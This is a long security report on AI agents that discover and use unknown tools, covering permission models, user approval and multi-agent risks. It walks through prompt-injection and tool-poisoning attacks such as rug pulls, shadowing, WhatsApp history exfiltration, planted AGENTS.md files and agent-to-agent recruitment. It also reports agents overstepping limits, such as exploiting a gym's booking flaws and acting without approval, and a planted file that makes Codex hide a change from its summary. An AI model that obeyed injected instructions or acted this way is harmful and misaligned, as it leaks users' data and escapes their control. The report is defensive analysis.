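A program can determine, in time proportional to the size of the network, whether a right can reach a given subject, even though subjects can create as many new subjects as they like. If two subjects cooperate, a single take or grant arrow between them lets them pass rights in both directions. Subjects connected by such arrows form an "island" in which any of them can get any right the others have, so the program only has to find the islands and certain paths between them.

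For example, suppose the traveller's agent can read her mailbox and has the grant right over the fare tool. The agent and the tool are then on the same island, so the tool could gain permission to read the mailbox. If no chain of take or grant arrows connects them, the tool can't gain that permission. This analysis assumes that every subject cooperates, which suits an agent that an attacker might hijack, though it may seem too pessimistic for ordinary users. Bishop also gives a test for whether a right can be stolen, meaning obtained without any owner giving it away.

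Small changes to the rules can make the question undecidable again. Bishop reports that in systems where nothing is ever deleted, the question is decidable if each command checks for one right, but not if it can check for two. The question is also decidable for "acyclic attenuating" systems, where a new subject never has more rights than its creator and creation can't go in a circle. For example, if search agents can create booking agents, booking agents can't create search agents, even indirectly. *The safety problem in access control* lists a 1992 proof by Ravi Sandhu that the question becomes undecidable in the same model if creation can go in a circle.

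Some recent designs for agents follow the attenuating rule. In *DelegateGuard* (2026), a trusted component turns the user's authorisation into a first grant that specifies the purpose, the types of data, the permitted operations and destinations, and how many times agents may pass it on. Each handover can narrow the grant but never widen it. Muruaga's scopes work similarly. Such designs are not yet standard. *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026) finds that no widely deployed authorisation system fully solves the problem for agents that delegate to one another.

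The restriction that makes these systems provably secure also makes it harder to get the visa. If the traveller's original grant doesn't cover her passport number, no agent or tool further down the chain can obtain it, however good the reason. She could include it from the start in case something needs it, but then any tool her agent meets could leak it. Otherwise the agent has to come back to her, or to someone she trusts, for a new grant.

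A proof about rights also doesn't cover what an agent tells others. Bishop uses a separate set of rules for information, because a person can learn what a document contains from someone who has permission to read it. For agents, controls on data, such as the labels in FIDES, serve this purpose.

### Replanning from a vetted catalogue

One way to stop an attacker from controlling the plan is to let the plan change only by adding tools from a catalogue that someone has already vetted. Each tool would have its own limits. The visa tool, for instance, might be allowed to receive a passport number and charge up to $100. A quarantined model would read the conference website and answer a narrow question, such as whether the traveller needs a visa. If the answer is yes, the planning model would write a new plan without reading the website. An attacker who controls the website could then cause an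 unnecessary visa appointment, but couldn't add a tool to the catalogue or raise a limit.

This works only if the planner includes a question about visas. A broader question, such as which kind of tool the task needs next, would cover more unforeseen needs, but it would also let the website select any kind of tool in the catalogue.

Zhou and Zhang recommend a similar process in stages. The user first permits some limited exploration. The agent then uses what it has learned to look for a plan π that does the job well enough and satisfies A(π) ⊆ G, where A(π) is the set of permissions the plan needs and G is the set the user has granted. The agent asks for more permissions only if it can't find such a plan.

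They stress the choice of plan because an agent can have only the permissions its plan requires and still have more than the task requires. Suppose one visa service requires only a passport number, and another also requires the traveller's complete travel history. If the agent picks the second service and asks only for the permissions that service needs, it has followed least privilege for that plan but revealed more than the task requires.

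Zhou and Zhang also warn against relying on short answers for protection. If a workflow asks a source whether a draft is approved for release, a bare "yes" can cause confidential data to leave the company. Safety depends on whether that source has the authority to approve the release. By the same reasoning, the conference website can provide evidence that the traveller needs a visa, but it cannot authorize the release of her passport number.

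There is little evidence on how much a vetted catalogue would reduce an agent's usefulness. The closest test is in *aiAuthZ* (2026), which put a gateway with a strict list of allowed actions in front of two recent models doing AgentDojo's banking tasks. Without attacks, the share of tasks completed fell from 100% to 80% on both models, because the gateway blocked a legitimate first payment to a new payee. No attacks succeeded with or without the gateway, although it did block seven calls that the attacks had induced. The test used only 20 task-attack pairs per condition and an old attack that new models recognise, so it can't show how much the gateway would help against a better attacker. But open-ended agents would often have the same problem with blocked actions, because they regularly encounter payees and tools that nobody has listed.

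### Policies that a model writes for each task

A person can't write the limits for every task, so *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) has a language model write them and uses ordinary software to control how they change. In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to follow the instructions in an email from Alice. At first, the only known step is to find the email, so the first policy allows only that search. The email contains a request to summarise the user's recent messages and post the summary on Slack, so the model proposes a new policy that also allows the agent to read email, look up the user's Slack name and post there.

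An SMT solver, a program that checks logical formulas, then compares the two policies. The new policy takes effect immediately unless it adds permissions, in which case it needs approval. For example, once the agent has found the user's Slack name, the policy automatically narrows so that the agent can post only to that name. If one of the messages then contains an injection telling the agent to forward the whole inbox to a stranger, the model that writes the policy might add permission to send email. The solver would detect the addition, and the approver could refuse it.

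Shi and colleagues call this property monotonic confinement, and prove that an agent's permissions can only shrink unless someone approves an expansion. This is the attenuating rule plus a way to request more permissions. The solver can always make the comparison because the policies are simple rules about the names and arguments of tools. The 1976 theorem makes this kind of restriction necessary.

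Progent reduced the success rate of attacks on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0% when GPT-4o was both the agent and the policy writer. On ASB, another benchmark of attacks on agents, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. The agents remained about as useful as before. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the agent, the rate on AgentDojo fell from 6.8% to 0.5%. Muruaga later tested Progent with handwritten policies, and no attack succeeded. The agent completed 59.7% of banking tasks and 88.5% of office tasks while under attack, about the same as with Muruaga's own system.

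Shi and colleagues obtained their main results with a setting that automatically approved every expansion, to imitate a careless user. The guarantee does not hold under that setting, so the results mostly show that a model can write sensible policies. When a person reviewed the first policy and every expansion, the attack success rate on AgentDojo fell to zero. Only 6% of policy changes were expansions, so the reviewer had few changes to check.

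These numbers would probably be worse for an agent that discovers tools. Every new tool requires an expansion, so the user would see more requests than in a benchmark where the tools are there from the start. The failures on ASB are also worrying because, in most of them, the attacker's tool seemed relevant to the task and had a name and description much like a legitimate tool's. Shi and colleagues doubt that even a person could spot such a tool without knowing beforehand which tools to trust. ASB's attack tools are fixed, but a dishonest provider in a public registry can keep rewriting a description until policy writers accept it.

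Other systems differ in what the policy writer reads and how much it can change. Conseca derives its policy only from context the developer has marked as trusted. This keeps injections out, but it would also keep out the visa requirement on the conference website. DRIFT predicts a sequence of tool calls with limits on their arguments, and can revise both during the task. Shi and colleagues object that neither system has a deterministic check on the policies its model writes. MiniScope uses an optimisation program to find the smallest set of permissions that covers the agent's proposed plan, but this doesn't help if the plan itself is needlessly intrusive. Prudentia, from 2026, addresses that problem by showing the planner the policies and data labels, so it can look for a plan that needs fewer approvals.

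*How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) reviewed 21 proposed systems that let permissions differ between users. It assessed them for three qualities: little effort for the user, formally defined rules, and enforcement that doesn't depend on a model's judgement. Every system had at least one, but none fully achieved all three. Only six clearly let users change or withdraw a permission later. Michael and Roesner think a system could have all three qualities, since some proposals already combine two.

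### Asking the user

Progent and staged authorisation both rely on someone to approve new permissions, so their security depends on how people respond to requests. Michael and Roesner also tried five commercial agents from Anthropic and OpenAI in May and June 2026. The products tended either to ask for approval constantly or to leave decisions to a reviewing model that users could barely control. Anthropic's Claude chatbot created an email draft without asking while set to "Needs approval", and said it had inferred permission from the request. ChatGPT's agent mode, which operates a remote browser, had no permission settings for that browser.

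The best evidence on how ordinary users behave comes from an experiment with no attacker. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people who don't work in software supervise a simulated agent through a day of email, travel and errands. The agent proposed 18 actions. Seven went beyond the user's request, such as reading the user's bank transactions to help with a trip budget or buying a $25 lounge pass. One group approved or refused every action. For a second group, a model allowed routine actions and referred the rest to the participant. A third group first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four consequences: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and reading private information.

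| Who decided | Approval requests per person | Excess actions approved when asked | Excess actions blocked overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user, every time | 18.0 | 40% | 60% |
| A model, then the user | 10.0 | 46% | 54% |
| The user's own rules | 10.9 | 67% | 40% |

The people who wrote their own rules were the least protected. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which left most decisions until the agent was running, and then they usually said yes. Of the 148 excess actions that went ahead in this group, people had explicitly approved 133.

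People who chose "never" for a category didn't get requests in it, so those who did get them may have been less cautious. This could explain part of the difference in approval rates, but not all of it. When asked, 19 of the group's 35 members approved the lounge pass. Even if all the others would have refused, that is 54% approval, compared with 32% among people who decided every action. Yan also added people to this group after the initial random assignment, and none of the money or data was real. People may be more careful with their own accounts, or less careful after a month of requests.

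In the second group, the model referred all seven excess actions to the user, along with three that the task required. If the system had refused everything the model flagged, it would have blocked all seven excess actions, but also the three required ones. People who received the same warnings approved nearly half of the excess actions. This shows that a correct warning often fails to stop a person, but the result comes from a single fixed set of 18 decisions, so it doesn't show that models are generally better judges.

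Rules about consequences suit an open-ended agent because they can cover tools that didn't exist when the user wrote the rules. For example, "Never delete anything" applies to any tool that the software can recognize as deleting things. Yan built a proxy for MCP in which Claude Sonnet 5 reads each new tool's name, description and inputs and assigns it to categories. In a test on deliberately difficult tools, "never" rules failed to stop 14% of the tools they should have blocked. Sending uncertain cases to the user reduced this to 11%. All the descriptions were honest, so the failure rate would presumably be higher if providers tried to hide what their tools do. Yan concludes that the classifier isn't reliable enough to be a security boundary on its own.

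Professional developers have trouble with approval requests too. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that the way users reviewed actions contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, the user had let the agent approve everything automatically, often to avoid hundreds of requests in a session. In 31, the request contained too little information for the user to judge it. For example, a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but the script can contain any code.

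Frequent approval therefore isn't good evidence of trust. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of people who work in software, cautions that it may reflect habit, tiredness or pressure to deliver. A system that learns a user's preferences from past answers could turn a tired "yes" into a permanent permission. According to usage data cited in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), experienced users of Claude Code turned on automatic approval more often but also interrupted the agent more often. They seem to watch the work instead of approving each step, which helps only if they notice a mistake before it becomes irreversible.

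Better requests might help. Zhou and Zhang suggest asking once for a group of related actions, stating what additional access the agent would get, and mentioning any less intrusive alternative. For the visa, such a request would list the service, the passport number, the appointment date and the $90 fee, and give the consulate's telephone line as another option. The traveller can probably tell from this whether she wants the appointment, but she still can't tell whether the service is honest.

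### Limits when nobody attacks

Permissions also have to constrain an agent that is only trying to do what its user asked. In August 2026, Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* reported on an Australian man whose AI assistant was booking fitness classes for him. The assistant found a flaw in the gym's booking system and used it to book classes months further ahead than the gym allowed. When he asked it to move him up a waitlist, it used another flaw to remove a stranger from the list. Axios describes the original request as innocuous, and no attacker was involved.

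A rule about which tools the agent could use would not have prevented this, because the task required the booking system. *Let the Agent Do It?* makes the same point about coding agents, which can stay within their permissions and still exceed the scope of the task. It adds that agents are designed to look for another route when someone refuses a request. A refusal therefore protects the user only if the limits also cover the other routes.

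The agent needed a rule about effects, such as "change only my own bookings". To enforce it, a runtime monitor would have to determine whose booking each request would change. Zhou and Zhang describe a system called AC4A that gets this kind of information from functions that the application supplies. That is reasonable for a well-built application, but the gym's system didn't check whose booking a request would cancel, so its developers might not have supplied a correct function for a monitor either. The surest remedy was for the gym's server to refuse to let one customer cancel another's place.

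Even a simple limit can fail by accident. Suppose the traveller lets an agent buy one visa appointment, and the payment times out after the service has charged her. Ordinary software can retry with the same reference number, which lets the service recognise the duplicate. An agent might try a different service, which wouldn't recognise that number, and pay for a second appointment. Zhou and Zhang recommend reserving part of the user's limit before each purchase and keeping it reserved until someone confirms what happened. With a limit of one appointment, the agent would have to find out whether the first payment went through before trying again.

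One proposal for unfamiliar tools is an "effect contract", which would list the data a tool can read, what it can send and to whom, and what it can change. A monitor could compare the contract with the user's policy before allowing a call, even if nobody had heard of the tool when the task began. However, the monitor will miss anything the tool does that the contract leaves out, and the tool's provider knows most about what it does. For example, the provider of a visa service knows most about what the service does with a passport number.

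## Whether an unknown tool can be checked, and stay as it was checked

A third party could check the visa service before the traveller's agent gives it a passport number. The check has to distinguish dishonest tools from honest ones, and its result has to stay true. App stores have checked phone software this way for years, with some failures. Tools for agents are harder to check because a tool's description alone can do harm, and the provider often runs the code on a machine that nobody else can inspect.

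### Descriptions that misdirect the agent

Invariant Labs, which develops security software for agents, coined the term "tool poisoning" in its *MCP Security Notification* (2025). Its example was a tool that added two numbers but also accepted a text input. The tool's description instructed the model to put the contents of the user's private files, including a login key, into that input and not to mention doing so. When Invariant tried the tool in the code editor Cursor, the agent complied. Cursor asked the user to approve the call, but the approval dialog did not show the stolen key.

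In a rug pull, the provider adds such instructions only after the user has approved a harmless description.

In an attack called shadowing, one tool's description changes how the agent uses another tool that the user trusts. This works because the harness puts every description into the same context. Invariant connected Cursor to a legitimate email tool and to a malicious tool for adding numbers, whose description contained a claim that all email had to go to a certain address for technical reasons. The agent then sent the user's email to that address, even when the user had named a different recipient. The same method could let a fare tool redirect messages that the traveller meant for her hotel, even if her agent never called the fare tool.

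### The WhatsApp demonstration

Six days later, Invariant Labs' *WhatsApp MCP Exploited* (2025) combined a rug pull with shadowing. An agent had access to two servers, a legitimate one that could read and send WhatsApp messages and one run by Invariant that offered a random fact of the day. The user approved the fact tool while its description was harmless. The second time Invariant's server started, it supplied a new description that made the agent send the user's chat history to the attacker's number in WhatsApp messages.

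The user had approved both tools, but the server changed the fact tool's description after she approved it, and the client didn't tell her. The agent never called the fact tool, so she had no suspicious call to refuse. She saw only a request to send a message through the WhatsApp tool, which she trusted. The recipient was a bare phone number, and the message looked like a short greeting because the stolen chats were hidden past the right edge of the box.

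Approving tools one by one assumes that each tool affects only its own calls, which isn't true when tools share a context. Running the malicious server in a sandbox would not have helped either, because the attack relied on the server's text, not its code.

Invariant also got an agent to leak the user's contacts by sending the user a WhatsApp message, without using a malicious server. This was somewhat harder because Invariant had to disguise the message as part of the tool's normal output. Invariant suspects that models give less weight to tool results than to tool descriptions. If so, a dishonest tool provider has an advantage over a stranger who can only send messages. Both experiments used the models and clients of early 2025, so they show how the attacks work but not how often they would succeed now.

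### Attacks on the choice of tool

*Prompt Injection Attack to Tool Selection in LLM Agents* (2025) presents ToolHijacker, an automated method for writing descriptions that get agents to choose a malicious tool. Each description has two parts. The method optimises the first so that the agent's tool search returns the tool, and the second so that the model chooses it over the other results. The attacker has no access to the target's search or model, so the method optimises both parts on an imitation of them.

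*MalTool* (2026) studies what a malicious tool's code does once an agent runs it. According to the paper, most research on malicious tools has concentrated on getting users to install them and agents to select them. In the study, coding models wrote malicious implementations. A tool like this can have an ordinary description with no hidden instructions for a scanner to find.

Attackers also have simpler ways to influence the choice. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) describes how attackers on ClawHub, OpenClaw's skill library, gave malicious skills names similar to those of popular ones and inflated their download counts and ratings. A vetted directory would remove the worst of these tools. But a provider that passes the vetting can still, without saying anything false, tune its description so that agents choose its overpriced fares over a competitor's.

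### How often poisoned descriptions work

Developers' system cards mostly cover hostile text in tool results, so other researchers have measured attacks through tool descriptions. *MCPTox* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) used 45 real MCP servers with 353 tools and 1,348 test cases, each of which added one tool with a poisoned description. An attack counted as successful if the model requested a harmful call to one of the server's legitimate tools. Across 20 model settings, the attacks succeeded 36.5% of the time on average, and 72.8% on OpenAI's o1-mini. No model refused more than 3% of the attacks.

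MCPTox also showed that poisoned descriptions need their own tests. When Wang and colleagues moved injections written for tool results into descriptions, almost none worked. To succeed, a description also had to state when the model should take the harmful step and give a plausible reason for it. But the models tested are now old, and the test only recorded the calls they requested, without running them.

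For *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks*, Shaikh and Montaruli (2026) ran the tools, testing 18 models in 12 setups in July 2026. Eleven setups used a framework (a ready-made kit for building agents), and one called the model directly. Each agent had access to a legitimate server with tools for files and web requests, a malicious server, and a folder containing a secret. The researchers ran 45 attack scenarios and recorded whether the agent made a call that helped the attacker and whether anything reached the attacker's address.

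The attacks succeeded in 2,113 of the 9,215 tests that produced a verdict, or 22.9%. This average depends heavily on the choice of models:

| Model | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 12.4% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 21.6% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 43.7% |
| Amazon Nova Pro | 49.7% |

The frameworks made much less difference. None had a deliberate defence against poisoned descriptions, and in nine of the 12 setups attacks succeeded between 23.4% and 26.1% of the time. The rate was lower for Pydantic AI, at 16.6%, because it doesn't allow two tools with the same name, which happened to block attacks that copied a trusted tool's name. AG2's rate was only 4.6% because it rarely completed the outgoing calls that the attacks needed. The rate was highest for smolagents, at 34.4%. It presents tools to the model as program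 code, and Shaikh and Montaruli suspect that this bypasses safety training based on ordinary tool definitions.

The attacker's address received the secret in only 255 tests, or 2.8%. In many of the others, the agent made the harmful call, but the tool was a dummy that sent nothing. These attacks would therefore probably steal a real user's data between 2.8% and 22.9% of the time.

The low rates for the newest Claude models are good evidence that training can protect against known forms of tool poisoning. They don't show how well the models would resist an attacker who adapts, because every model faced the same 45 scenarios, all based on published techniques that the models may have seen in training. Recognising an attack also didn't always prevent it. In four of the ten successful attacks on Sonnet 5, the model identified the prompt injection and then made the harmful call anyway.

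### What audits of public tools have found

Honest providers publish unsafe tools too. *ToFu* (Ananto, Prevost-Avenel and colleagues, 2026) looks for flaws in tools by fuzzing, which means giving a program many unusual inputs to see what goes wrong. Ordinary fuzzing looks for crashes, but an unsafe tool may not crash, so ToFu uses each tool's documentation to work out what its inputs should be. For example, if an input should be a file in the user's workspace, ToFu tries files outside the workspace and checks whether the tool opens them.

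The team tested 3,405 tools on 273 open-source MCP servers and verified 253 flaws, which affected 343 tools (about 10%) on 118 servers (about 43%). These flaws are security holes, not signs of a dishonest provider. An attacker could exploit them by getting a model to pass a hostile value to the tool. When ToFu can run a tool's code itself, it can monitor which files and addresses the tool uses. With a remote tool, it can check only whether the tool accepts inputs that should be rejected.

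Malicious skills were common on ClawHub in early 2026, when anyone with a week-old GitHub account could publish one. Researchers named the largest campaign ClawHavoc. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* reports that investigators traced at least 1,184 malicious skills to 12 accounts, one of which had published 677. The skills installed programs that stole passwords, access keys and cryptocurrency wallets.

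Estimates of how common malicious skills are vary widely. *ASTELD* (2026) gives the counts by the security companies Koi Security and Bitdefender, *Security of OpenClaw Agents* (2026) cites a study called ToxicSkills, and *SKILLLITE* (2026) describes a survey of several public registries:

| Count | Skills examined | Malicious | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koi Security, first audit of ClawHub | 2,857 | 341 | 12% |
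| Bitdefender, later scan of ClawHub | over 10,700 | over 824 | about 8% |
| ToxicSkills | 3,984 | 76 | 2% |
| Survey of public registries | 98,380 | 157 | 0.2% |

The counts cover different places and dates and are based on different definitions of malice. The last one includes only skills whose behaviour confirmed they were malicious, so it probably misses some. Even a rate of 0.2% matters if an agent can be steered towards particular tools, because its chance of choosing a malicious one may then be higher than 0.2%.

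*MalSkillBench* (2026) examined 703 malicious skills from ClawHub. Of these, 607 (86.3%) used an old trick: they offered an ordinary service but required the user or agent to install something else first, which was the malware. A few attacked the agent itself, including one that rewrote the agent's instructions to make it a "sovereign" agent that would spread the skill further.

### A planted instruction file

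A malicious instruction can also reach an agent without passing through any registry. Coding agents look for a file called AGENTS.md in the folder where they start, and treat it as standing instructions. In October 2026 the security company Forever found such a file in a customer's Downloads folder. Forever Security's *Markdown Is the New Executable* explains that the file looked like ordinary engineering notes but contained an instruction to install function-color, a malicious code package. Forever's software blocked the installation.

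Forever then ran the attacker's file on a test machine. OpenAI's Codex carried out the attacker's command in more than 90% of attempts, according to *An AGENTS.md file in Downloads can hijack Codex and Claude Code* (2026). Forever also reproduced the attack on Claude Code. It doesn't know how the file got onto the customer's machine, but it showed that a web page can save such a file to Downloads without the user clicking anything. About half of its customers had run a coding agent in their Downloads folder.

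The 90% is the success rate of one finished attack, tested by a company that sells protection against it. The rate is high partly because the agent followed the instructions in its folder, as its developers intended. Forever concludes that OpenAI and Anthropic have nothing to patch. That seems too pessimistic, because operating systems can mark files that came from the web, and a harness could refuse to treat marked files as instructions.

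Such a rule would not stop every planted file. NVIDIA's *Mitigating Indirect AGENTS.md Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* describes a test in which a compromised code library detected that it was running under Codex and wrote an AGENTS.md file itself. The file directed Codex to add a five-minute delay to the user's program and leave the change out of its summary. An agent that installs one bad tool can receive new standing instructions from it, regardless of the tool's description.

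### How much scanners catch

Shaikh and Montaruli built a simple scanner that flags a description if it contains typical instruction phrases or encoded text, or is unusually long. It caught 20 of their 45 attack scenarios. The other 25 put the instruction somewhere other than the description or worded it in a way the rules didn't cover, for example as a company policy or in another language. Attacks that combined a foreign language with a false compliance requirement succeeded 66% of the time, one of the highest rates in the study.

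The scanner also flagged nine of 125 harmless descriptions, or 7.2%. Suppose a registry has 10,000 tools, 100 of them are poisoned, and the scanner performs as it did in the test. It would flag about 44 of the poisoned tools and 713 of the harmless ones. Only about one warning in 17 would be correct, and a reviewer might soon stop reading the warnings carefully.

False alarms are hard to avoid because honest providers also write commands to the model. *1.384 herramientas MCP analizadas* (Blanco, 2026) reports on a survey of 1,384 tools from 28 servers. A scanner flagged nine descriptions, all of them harmless. One, from Amazon's cloud division, insisted that the model call another tool first, which is also how many poisoned descriptions begin.

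More elaborate scanners read the code or have a language model judge each description. Ananto and colleagues cite a study that found wide disagreement among scanners for MCP servers. A detector called MindGuard does better, and 94% to 99% of its warnings are correct, according to Shaikh and Montaruli. But it needs access to the model's internal activity, which developers who rent a model over the internet don't have. Attackers can also write descriptions designed to evade scanners. Shaikh and Montaruli report that *MCP-ITP* (2026), an automated method for generating poisoned descriptions, had a success rate of 84.2% while evading detection.

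An AI agent that inspects unknown tools needs its own sandbox, with no passwords or private data inside, because the tools' code can take over the agent. The "Friendly Fire" attack in AI Now Institute's *Exploit Brief* is an example.

*ASTELD* argues that skills are harder to scan than ordinary software packages, because a skill can do harm in plain language with no malicious code. It therefore calls VirusTotal, the malware scanner OpenClaw adopted after ClawHavoc, insufficient. Some skills do harm this way, but most of those in *MalSkillBench* led to conventional malware. Ordinary security software on the user's machine had a chance to stop that malware when it arrived, even if a scan of the skill's text had found nothing.

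### Whether pinning, signing and trials close the gap

Pinning a tool's description, so that the client notices any change, would have exposed the WhatsApp attack the second time the server started. Invariant recommended pinning in its first post on tool poisoning. More than a year later, Shaikh and Montaruli found that none of their 12 setups compared a tool's description with an earlier version.

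They sent five reports of such weaknesses to four organisations, which rejected them all. The maintainers of MCP's software kit replied that protection against rug pulls comes from "host-side review of tool calls". LangChain's maintainers said their library was supposed to pass descriptions on unchanged, and Microsoft said its documentation already describes MCP servers as trusted. These answers make some sense for a developer who picks each server, since a library can't determine which servers its user trusts, but they don't help an open-ended agent, which connects to servers that nobody has decided to trust. In the WhatsApp demonstration, the user could review the tool call, but the dialog hid the part that would have revealed the attack.

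Pinning a tool to a reviewed version works only if the software checks that it received that version. *When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector* (Trent, 2026) describes a flaw called Plugin4Shell, which researchers disclosed in September 2026. Plugin marketplaces had pinned each plugin to a reviewed version. Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI requested that version but never verified that the code they received matched it, so an attacker could substitute other code. Developers can fix this kind of mistake, but all four of these leading products had made it.

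Even a correct pin misses some changes. PolicyLayer, a security vendor, describes servers that behave normally until a certain date, a certain number of calls or a particular input, and then start stealing data while their descriptions stay the same. The things a pinned file refers to can also change. In the llms.txt test that Schneier described, the files pointed to package names that nobody had registered. An inspector could have approved and pinned one of these files, and the pin would still have matched after an attacker registered the name.

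There is less evidence on signing. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* points out that nothing distinguished the 12 ClawHavoc accounts from honest new publishers in advance, because no marketplace ties publications to a verified identity. Signatures from verified publishers would have made it easier to remove all 677 skills from one account at once, and perhaps to find the person responsible, but they would not have shown that the first skill was malicious. Signing also fails if an attacker gets into the publisher's release process. In the January 2026 attack on the coding assistant Cline, the malicious package went out as an official update, according to Krebs on Security, so a signature applied during the release would have been valid.

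Trial runs can catch harmful behaviour that a tool's description leaves out, and anything they find is strong evidence. But a dishonest provider can design a tool to misbehave only after a trigger that the trial doesn't contain. Trail of Bits' *How MCP servers can steal your conversation history* (2025) describes a poisoned tool description that does nothing until the user types a common phrase such as "thank you", then makes the model send the attacker the whole conversation. The trigger could also be something that looks like a password or an account number, which a tester might not think to include.

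A provider can also attack only a few customers. Suppose the fare tool steals from one traveller in 500, chosen at random, and a directory tests it with 100 invented travellers. The directory would miss the theft about 82% of the time. Using 1,500 invented travellers would reduce this to 5%, but only if the provider couldn't tell them from real customers. Tests that use realistic decoy data and continue after the tool is approved would be harder to evade, because the provider would never know when testing had ended.

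### App stores and package registries

App stores show that large-scale vetting can stop a lot. Google reported that in 2024 it blocked 2.36 million apps from its Play store for breaking its policies. That number includes many violations other than malware, and it doesn't show how many bad apps got through. In 2015, apps containing malicious code passed Apple's review. Their developers had unknowingly built the code in by using a tampered copy of Apple's programming tools. The developers were honest and Apple knew who they were, so neither identity checks nor signatures would have caught the problem.

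A phone's operating system also limits the harm from apps that pass the app store's vetting. It keeps apps apart and requires permission for the camera, contacts and location. A bad game can't change how the banking app works just by having a misleading description. Agent tools lack this separation when their descriptions share a context, so equally good vetting would protect an agent's user less than it protects a phone's owner.

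Package registries are closer to the way agents find tools. Npm (for JavaScript) and PyPI (for Python) let strangers publish code without a reviewer's approval, and malicious packages regularly get in. Function-color, the package in the planted file, belonged to a campaign that went unnoticed for about two years, according to Forever. In 2018 a volunteer who had taken over the popular npm package event-stream added a component that later stole from users of one bitcoin wallet. The harmful code ran only inside that wallet's software, so developers who tested the package elsewhere saw nothing wrong.

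Once someone finds a malicious package, though, registries respond fairly well. Npm removed function-color, and Forever's software recognised the name and blocked the installation. Invariant compares rug pulls to PyPI packages that turn harmful after people trust them, but PyPI and npm don't let a publisher replace the files of a released version. So a developer who pins a version and its hash keeps the code that someone inspected, and security researchers can all examine the same copy.

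A remote MCP server offers no such copy. The provider can run different code for each customer, and after a theft it can restore the harmless version before anyone investigates. A registry could prevent this by running the tools itself from code that reviewers have read. This would work for a currency converter or a calendar tool. But a fare tool has to query airlines, and a visa service has to send passport numbers to a consulate, so part of their work would still happen on machines the registry can't inspect.

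## Whether damage stays contained when agents deal with agents

A registry could run a currency converter on its own machines, but not the hotel's booking agent, which belongs to the hotel and may behave differently depending on what other guests have written to it. Even if the hotel and the traveller have each secured their own agent as well as anyone can, there is still dispute over whether the two agents are secure when they work together.

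*Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (Anderson, 2026) argues that a group of agents can lack a safety property that every member has, and can have dangerous abilities that no member has. Its clearest example is a spying campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. A hacking group had Claude break the campaign into tasks that looked harmless, then gave the tasks to other copies of Claude. Each copy saw only its own task, which it had little reason to refuse, and Anthropic's monitoring missed the pattern.

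Dishonest partners could split up a request in the same way. The airline's agent might ask for the traveller's home address to deliver delayed luggage, and the hotel's agent might ask for the dates of her stay. Both requests are reasonable, but anyone who sees both answers knows when her home will be empty.

Attacks spread between agents most simply through text, because one agent's output is untrusted content for the next. An honest agent can copy a hostile sentence from a guest's message into its reply, and the next agent then receives that sentence from a partner with a genuine Agent Card. Peters-Gill and colleagues found this problem even among agents that all ran CaMeL, when one agent treated another's untrusted data as an instruction from its user.

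### A harmless agent that recruits a stronger one

Authority can also pass along a chain of agents. ServiceNow sells software for handling support tickets, and its Now Assist agents can find one another and share work. Aaron Costello, then head of security research at AppOmni, tested this feature in 2025 with two of ServiceNow's ready-made agents. One reads and categorizes tickets, and the other can read, create and change records.

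Costello set up a user who could file tickets but not read anyone else's. In a ticket description, this user instructed any agent reading it to first copy the text of a confidential ticket into this one, or to find other agents that could if it couldn't. An administrator then asked the sorting agent to handle the ticket. The sorting agent recruited the record-keeping agent, which copied the confidential text to where the user could read it. Both agents had the administrator's permissions because Now Assist agents normally run with the permissions of whoever starts the task. In other tests, Costello got agents to give a user administrator rights and to email records to an outsider. ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout.

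A review of only the sorting agent's own tools would have found little to worry about, because the agent gained the tool it lacked through the discovery feature. By default, ServiceNow put agents that a customer published to the same channel into one team and let them discover each other. The Hacker News (2025) reports that ServiceNow said the system works as intended and updated its documentation to explain the risks.

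AppOmni, which sells a product that monitors these agents, recommends separate teams for separate tasks and human approval for powerful actions. It doesn't report how often the attack worked. The theft was easier because both agents belonged to one company and ran with one person's permissions. The hotel's agent has no access to the traveller's mailbox unless her agent grants it, and software that narrows authority at each handover would limit that access.

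### A partner that asks for a little more

A dishonest partner may be able to cause harm without hidden commands, by doing useful work for several messages and asking for something extra along the way. *ConVerse* (Gomaa, Salem and Abdelnabi, 2025) tested this with an assistant that had access to an invented user's emails, calendar and financial records. The assistant planned a trip, a house purchase or an insurance package with an outside agent that offered real options but also tried to get the assistant to reveal private details or take an unauthorised action.

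The benchmark has 12 users and 864 attacks, and the researchers ran it on seven models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. Depending on the model, 37% to 88% of the privacy attacks succeeded, as did 2% to 60% of the security attacks. The more capable models completed more of the tasks but also leaked more.

Privacy was harder to protect because the outside agent needed some of the information. For example, a property agent should know that the buyers want a guest room, but not that one buyer's parents visit every month from Vancouver. Refusing to discuss guests at all would make the assistant less useful. Some of the attacks on security were much more brazen. In one, the assistant was supposed to check the user's calendar for free times to view houses, and the outside agent tried to get it to cancel a fertility consultation, saying this would reduce stress.

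The high rates may overstate the risk. About 61% of the security attacks were attempts to upsell, which human estate agents also do. Gomaa and colleagues wrote the privacy attacks with access to the users' files, so the outside agent knew what to ask for, while a real hotel would often have to guess. The models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better. Still, the attacks were polite requests with plausible reasons, so a filter that looks for commands would probably miss them.

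Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian warn that in a long relationship, an attacker who shapes an agent's early exchanges could influence what it later accepts as normal. Even without an attacker, agents can lose track of what they are allowed to do. OpenAI tested its always-on agents, called dots, on a series of related tasks with changing permissions. With five tasks between the first and the last, the agent moderately exceeded its permissions in 8.6% of runs, for example by carrying information from one task into an unrelated one. With ten, it did so in 19.7%. None of the violations was severe.

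### Agents of Chaos

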